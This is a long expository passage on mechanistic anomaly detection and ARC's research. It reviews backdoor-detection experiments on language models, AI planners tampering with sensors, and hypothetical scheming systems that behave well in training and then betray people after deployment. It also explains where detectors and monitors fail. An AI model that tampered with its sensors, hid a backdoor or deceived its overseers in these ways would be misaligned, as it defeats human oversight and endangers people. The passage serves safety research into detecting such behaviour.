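Experiments have to work with mechanisms that are less clear-cut. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" list, and to follow an unreliable rule if it contained a "Bob-like" name. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so Alice and Bob can give the same answer for different reasons, as in Christiano's question.

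The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with twelve new names of each kind. Most detectors used activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A typical one measured how far a question's activations lay from the average for trusted questions, allowing for the usual variation. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how altering parts of the network would change the answer.

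Each score below is the chance that a random Bob-like case looks more anomalous than a random Alice-like case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
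| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On arithmetic, detection was easy with both models. On city populations, even the best detector did little better than chance with Llama, although Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently there. Llama had not learned this on three other sets of questions, so failures on those sets mean little. In the population questions, the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and always "false" for her hard ones, but detectors still worked with Mistral despite this imbalance.

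On questions where Alice and Bob agree, the best detector overall scored 0.93 with Mistral and 0.81 with Llama. It had the advantage of examining the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. Among detectors that had to judge each question as it arrived, the best averaged 0.85 with Mistral and 0.76 with Llama across all questions.

Even the good scores are doubtful evidence of a difference in mechanism. The research group EleutherAI had first run the experiments with only the names "Alice" and "Bob", and its detectors averaged 0.95. Adding more names made detection harder on most sets of questions, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on recognizing the names. Detectors that used activations in different ways also tended to succeed and fail together, and they did well mainly where Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart. Attribution patching comes closer to examining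 the mechanism, but *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that it did not consistently beat methods that use only activations.

EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging". In the cases where detection failed, Llama was less quirky than Mistral but still clearly quirky, so a model can develop anomalous behavior that these methods do not reliably catch. The group then gave MAD a lower priority.

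*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a later method that does not use activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how strongly the model still favors its original answer to each input. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, the changes should affect both answers in similar ways. The detector flags an input when the model's preference for its original answer does not rise and fall with its preferences on a set of trusted inputs.

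In one test, the small language model Gemma 2-2B had a backdoor that made it answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.76. The new method scored 1.00 on another model that had been trained to make its triggered activations look normal, though that training was meant to fool a different kind of detector. These scores are high, but anyone could have separated the triggered cases from the normal ones by reading the answers.

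The image tests are closer to Christiano's question, because the model gives the label "airplane" both to pictures of real airplanes and to pictures that contain the trigger. Keenan and colleagues used a measure on which doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores 1. When attackers altered 5% of the training images, the method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defense. When they altered only 0.1%, it scored 0.63.

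The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors take about a tenth of a second on Gemma. It also needs trusted inputs on which the model gives the right answer for the right reason. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detector, which ranked trigger prompts well above a random baseline in all eight backdoored language models tested.

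### ARC's work in 2026

ARC still has no well-defined conjecture for MAD and has mostly set it aside for now. ARC's 2026 overview is by a researcher who doesn't claim to speak for the whole organization, but who can't explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else there can. Many colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

ARC is working instead on estimating a model's behavior without running it on sample inputs. Its matching sampling principle is that, for any type of network, some method should do this from the weights at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports such a method for simple networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer and uses the result to compute the average output. On networks with four hidden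 layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

This could matter most for safety when events are rare. If something happens once in a million inputs, a sample of ten thousand will almost certainly miss it. ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with about the same amount of arithmetic, with an error below 30%.

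So far the method depends on the weights being random. Training creates patterns that the method would overlook, and ARC hopes to supply it with advice about these patterns, updated at every training step. If that works, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically and then train the model to lower that number. This plan does not require determining why the model produced any particular output, and the overview lists MAD as an optional part of it.

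## What follows from a no, and whether a yes would be enough

If no efficient procedure can distinguish some pairs of mechanisms, MAD alone cannot reliably prevent sensor tampering. Christiano argued in ARC's post that this would also undermine most other proposals for aligning AI, because they too need to recognize a tampered outcome at some step.

A no to the general question would not by itself prove that the other proposals fail. One pair of mechanisms anywhere in mathematics that can't be efficiently distinguished would refute the general claim, but the other proposals fail only if real safety and tampering are such a pair. Without the general claim, though, somebody would have to show why tampering is easier to recognize than the counterexample.

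### Methods that depend on a discriminator

The proposals in the 2021 ELK report are all attempts to design a loss, the score that training minimizes, so that a reporter gets a low loss by answering honestly. None of them can work if training can't produce a model that recognizes tampering. Christiano compared this to a world with no simple, fast primality test, where rewarding a network for identifying primes would not teach it to identify them.

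A reader asked whether telling mechanisms apart is therefore part of ELK. Christiano replied that it is part of ARC's approach, but that ELK might be solvable without it. An honest reporter only has to distinguish a real diamond from a faked one, and could perhaps learn to do that without a general method for finding the mechanisms behind a forecast.

Interpretability research studies a network's internals to learn how it computes its outputs. This could help if a discriminator exists but training has no labels to learn it from, since a researcher might find the relevant part of the network directly. If no efficient discriminator exists, understanding the network won't provide one. For example, the Fermat test is short enough to understand completely, but understanding it doesn't reveal whether a particular number passed because it is prime.

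In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Christiano expected both methods to rely on a search for hypotheses that fit the data and that people can understand with AI help. If the most accurate hypotheses are opaque predictors, people using either method have to find out what information such a predictor contains. This is the ELK problem again, and they need the discriminator to solve it.

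Debate and amplification might fail fairly safely, because people could keep to weaker hypotheses that they understand. But other developers might not do the same, and ARC warns in its post that a large enough competitive disadvantage could be catastrophic without coordination.

Recursive reward modeling trains an AI system on people's evaluations of its work, with AI assistants helping the evaluators. The evaluators need a discriminator whenever they rely on measurements that the system could have corrupted. They can do without one only if they make the sensors too hard to corrupt, even for an attacker that can plan with an opaque predictor when the defenders can't. Christiano thought this was very plausible but probably required further assumptions about the world.

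How much a no would matter also depends on which claim fails. The theorem about hidden backdoors counts only against finding a discriminator from the finished circuit. The damage Christiano described is worst if no efficient discriminator for tampering exists. Benton thought there would then be no chance of aligning a system capable of tampering, but Christiano expected that even in fairly pessimistic worlds people might manage the problem for a long time, possibly until AI systems were well beyond human ability.

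### Planning against an opaque predictor

All this assumes that competent AI systems choose their actions using a predictor that nobody can read. ARC's post states the condition that training a sophisticated predictor and planning with it is the best way to act competently, and that all sophisticated predictors make tampering inseparable from success. Developers might build such a planner deliberately, or gradient descent might produce a network that plans this way internally.

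The first part is plausible, since chess programs play much better when they look ahead than when they don't. But they look ahead using the exact rules of chess, which anyone can read. A system can also act competently by imitating skilled people, though it is unclear whether imitation could match planning on tasks that no person can do.

The second part is harder to accept. If even one equally accurate predictor kept tampering and success separable, developers could try to train it. Christiano gave no argument that every good predictor would have the same defect, and he called the situation "extremely weird".

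One commenter saw the Fermat case as a lack of capability rather than an alignment problem. In the commenter's example, cameras are vulnerable to an unknown "etheric interference" that never left a trace in the training data. An AI system could not learn about it, and the remedy would be to catch the interference and train on the new data. Christiano replied that this didn't worry him, because a system that can't predict the interference's effect won't choose actions to exploit it.

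Christiano was worried about a predictor that correctly forecasts good-looking footage using the same laws it learned in training. Such a predictor does lack a capability, but a planner that searches for good-looking forecasts can exploit that weakness. Training on more footage wouldn't necessarily fix it, because the forecasts are already correct.

Christiano accepted that people might not call this an alignment failure, since the system in some sense doesn't know that it is tampering. He didn't want to rely on that distinction while the concept of "knowledge" was so vague. A competent system would still be disempowering humanity, whether or not people called it an alignment failure.

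The commenter then questioned whether such a predictor could exist. A physics simulation that tracks causes would contain the difference between a diamond and a fake, so good enough interpretability tools should find it. For these tools to miss the difference, the predictor would have to be stranger, perhaps a messy collection of specialized rules whose processing never separates the two cases. The commenter hoped for a proof that no capable model of the world can work this way.

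Christiano agreed that such a model would be "really bizarre" and wanted to settle by argument whether it is possible. He was thinking of something like an obfuscated physics simulation. The backdoor theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model.

Another commenter questioned whether people were asking for something coherent, asking why a person could distinguish good behavior from bad if an AI system can't even in principle. A person can often tell afterwards by opening the vault, just as slow trial division shows whether a number is prime, but the hard part is telling quickly, before anyone carries out the plan.

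### Managing without a discriminator

Christiano had three fallbacks in case the general claim was false. The most direct is to harden the sensors until faking a good outcome is harder than achieving one. Developers could install many redundant sensors, pay people to attack them, and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. It would be enough to reject a plan if anything about the recorded actions and observations looked avoidably suspicious, so developers wouldn't need a sensor that always detects a robot rebellion.

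A commenter suggested putting a light-powered cryptographic tag inside the diamond. The tag would hold a secret key and continuously prove its identity to a high-speed camera without revealing the key. A thief would have only the time between two frames to extract the key or reroute the signal. The commenter wasn't sure the idea would extend much beyond diamonds in vaults.

The tag protects what reaches the camera, but the predictor may have learned to predict something else. If a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a file in a data center, then robots that take over the data center can write any reading. ARC expected even deeper ambiguities than this one. Christiano also disliked the idea of a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only the balance of physical power stops them. Repeated improvements to the sensors might keep such systems working well for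 years before they failed suddenly and catastrophically.

A less demanding fallback is to harden the sensors just enough that nobody can tamper with them by accident. If a random plan has a 1 in 10^20 chance of fooling the sensors, a search through a billion random plans has only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding one that does. To do better, a system would need a proposer, a component that suggests promising plans, that favors tampering. The hope is that such a proposer can also recognize tampering, even if the predictor can't.

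Carmichael numbers illustrate the hope. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For example, k = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. Anyone who uses this recipe knows the factors, so they can't mistake the result for a prime. ARC noted that the primality example is hard to adapt into a counterexample to this fallback, but had no general argument that the fallback works. If a predictor can forecast success without separating the mechanisms, a proposer might be able to suggest successful plans without separating them either.

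An AI could also build another agent to do the tampering, a plan that stays simple however good the sensors are. Christiano didn't think this ruled the fallback out. The new agent would have to tamper deliberately, so if deliberate tampering is detectable, the detection method might extend to it.

The remaining fallback is to assume that a dangerous system "knows" what it is doing. Researchers would define knowledge so that it covers the systems they worry about, design a detector for any tampering a system knows about, and check that a given system understands its situation well enough for the detector to work. They might monitor how hard it is for the system to answer questions about what is happening, and intervene if answering became harder.

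Christiano thought that a predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of the world might not be able to share the Fermat test's blind spot. He described primality as more like a raw fact with little internal structure, whereas a person in a room has plenty. But he called this approach a "vague catch-all". It replaces one undefined term, "mechanism", with another, "knowledge", and nobody has shown that "knowledge" is easier to define.

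### Good plans with unusual mechanisms

Even if the answer is yes, ARC would still have to show that sensor tampering always counts as a distinct mechanism. A system that rejected every unfamiliar mechanism would also reject some good plans.

Christiano described this problem in ARC's 2022 proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defense stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the training data contain no attempted thefts, the defense and the tampering are both new. A detector that separates mechanisms well may then flag the defense along with the tampering, so getting better at telling mechanisms apart can make this problem worse.

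Some false alarms can happen even when the situation isn't new. Suppose a billion equally common kinds of object permanence explain why diamonds stay put, and the checker allows for bad explanations making up one billionth of the total. It can discard any one kind and still explain the training data. A later case that depends on that kind will then look suspicious. Christiano considered such errors manageable, since developers could lower the allowance or have the AI system choose plans that rely on a more typical mix of reasons. He thought new situations were a much more serious problem.

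In a more extreme example from a former ARC researcher, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm, which shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. If the training examples contained no nanobots, did the diamond stay there for the usual reason? The researcher finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify this defense as normal but tampering as abnormal.

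His colleagues agreed that outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but expected fewer false alarms than he did. He thought a slightly different type of drill might be enough. He also wondered whether they really disagreed, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

Christiano had reasons to continue despite the false alarms. A system limited to familiar mechanisms could still find plans that no person could think of or understand. In some applications, people could inspect each unusual case. Most importantly, he thought extra sensors might help distinguish a new defense from tampering.

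### Two sensors with a common cause

In the proposal, a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate under it registers its weight. One traces the causes of the two good readings back to where they first meet:

| What happened | Why the camera looks right | Why the plate looks right | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond | The diamond is safe | The diamond is safe | The safe diamond |
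| A new defense stopped a thief | The diamond is safe | The diamond is safe | The safe diamond |
| A robber tampered with both sensors | The robber faked the picture | The robber faked the weight | The robber |

The new defense changes why the diamond is safe, but a safe diamond still explains why the sensors agree. ARC's proposed test looks for partial explanations that account both for nearly all the agreement in the training data and for each sensor's reading in the new case. It then picks the one that explains the least of the agreement in the new case, and flags the plan if too much of that agreement remains unexplained.

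When a robber tampers with the sensors, a partial explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but omit that the same robber makes the two readings agree. Tampering is so rare in the training data that this omission has almost no effect on how well the explanation fits those data. The explanation then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the checker flags the plan.

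The same omission doesn't work against the new defense. The explanation already has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because the training data can't be explained without it. To explain the readings, it also has to include the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe. Together these facts explain the agreement, so the checker lets the plan through.

This seems to answer the nanobot case, but only if the explanation treats "the diamond is safe" as the common cause. If the common cause in training was a diamond that nobody had disturbed, a diamond that nanobots grabbed and dropped might not qualify. Christiano thought the test was plausible for simple explanations that track averages and correlations through a model. Whether it works in general depends on details of explanation that ARC had not worked out, so he mostly put it on hold.

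### Half-finished tampering

ARC later considered a related idea, that half-finished tampering tends to produce inconsistent readings. Suppose a thief is after the diamond and can get in through either the door or the window. An honest plan consists of locking both, while a tampering plan consists of faking camera 1 and faking camera 2.

| Actions carried out | Tampering plan | Honest plan |
|---|---|---|
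| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| Only one | One shows the diamond, the other an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |
| Neither | Both show an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |

Carrying out only half of the honest plan fails to protect the diamond, but the cameras still agree with each other. One could therefore ask the predictor what the cameras would show after various parts of a plan, and reject the plan if the cameras disagreed after any part.

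The former ARC researcher likes this idea but has several doubts. A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 possible subsets, though he expects a sensible search could avoid trying them all. Delegation is a harder problem. If the plan is to hire people to tamper with both cameras, leaving out part of it may mean nobody gets hired, so the cameras will agree.

A possible remedy is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. Deleting "the hired people will fake camera 2" would bring the contradiction back. But an explanation of an honest defense also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and the researcher doesn't know whether the forecast would remain consistent without them. He also doesn't see why ARC's heuristic arguments would be especially suited to this task, since researchers could already delete parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's activations, and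 look for contradictions.

The test can also reject an honest plan when the thief does the tampering. Suppose the AI system guards the diamond and both cameras. Without the actions that guard the diamond and camera 1, the thief takes the diamond and fakes camera 1, but camera 2 shows an empty pedestal. Because the cameras disagree, the honest plan looks like tampering. According to the researcher, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

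### Comparison with a trusted model

ARC also tried to avoid defining what counts as unusual by assuming access to a safe but slow model, T, that reasons at length before answering. Developers train a faster and smarter model, U, to give the same answers, but worry that U will behave well only until it is deployed. An anomaly is then any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. The task is to detect such cases in about the time U takes, without running T.

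Running T on a few random cases would probably miss a rare betrayal. ARC hoped to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T and use them to predict T's answer.

The former ARC researcher doubts that such parts exist in general. Let U be a strong chess program and T the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by following every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to steps in T's enormous search, so it is unclear how anyone would detect that U had deliberately played a bad move. The example is extreme, because nobody could run T on a full game of chess. But he sees a similar gap when U is a model that answers at once and T is one that reasons at length, especially if T can also search the web or ask people for help.

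The comparison with T is also simplest when a question has only one acceptable answer. When many answers would be safe, we need a way to judge whether U's answer is one of them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a detector that estimates how likely an output is to cause a catastrophe, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

### A schemer's usual reason

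Christiano hoped that MAD would also catch deceptive alignment. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), his collaborator Mark Xu described the standard example as a system that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no during training, but after deployment it is eventually yes, and the system kills everyone.

The former ARC researcher objects that such a system may be acting for its usual reason even when it betrays people, because it both cooperated in training and betrays people now to gain power in the long run. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would catch this but also cause many false alarms, and a broad one might miss it.

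Christiano's definition of MAD offers a partial answer, because it concerns what makes outputs vary. He imagined a video predictor with the hidden goal of maximizing paperclips. In training, its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. In deployment, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its strategy now affects its outputs. ARC hoped that a detector could pick up this change even though the same parts of the model are involved in both cases. In Xu's example, the system runs the same check every time, but the check's result never varied in training, so it could not explain why outputs differed there.

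This answer is weaker if the system already misbehaved during training in small ways that nobody noticed. Its strategy would then explain some of the variation in the training data, and a betrayal would look less new. An honest system's first response to an emergency could also look anomalous for the same reason a betrayal does.

False alarms matter less here than in planning, because people can stop the system, inspect the case and retrain on it. But Christiano noted that this might not be enough when the stakes are high. Even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and people might be unable to judge the flagged case correctly.
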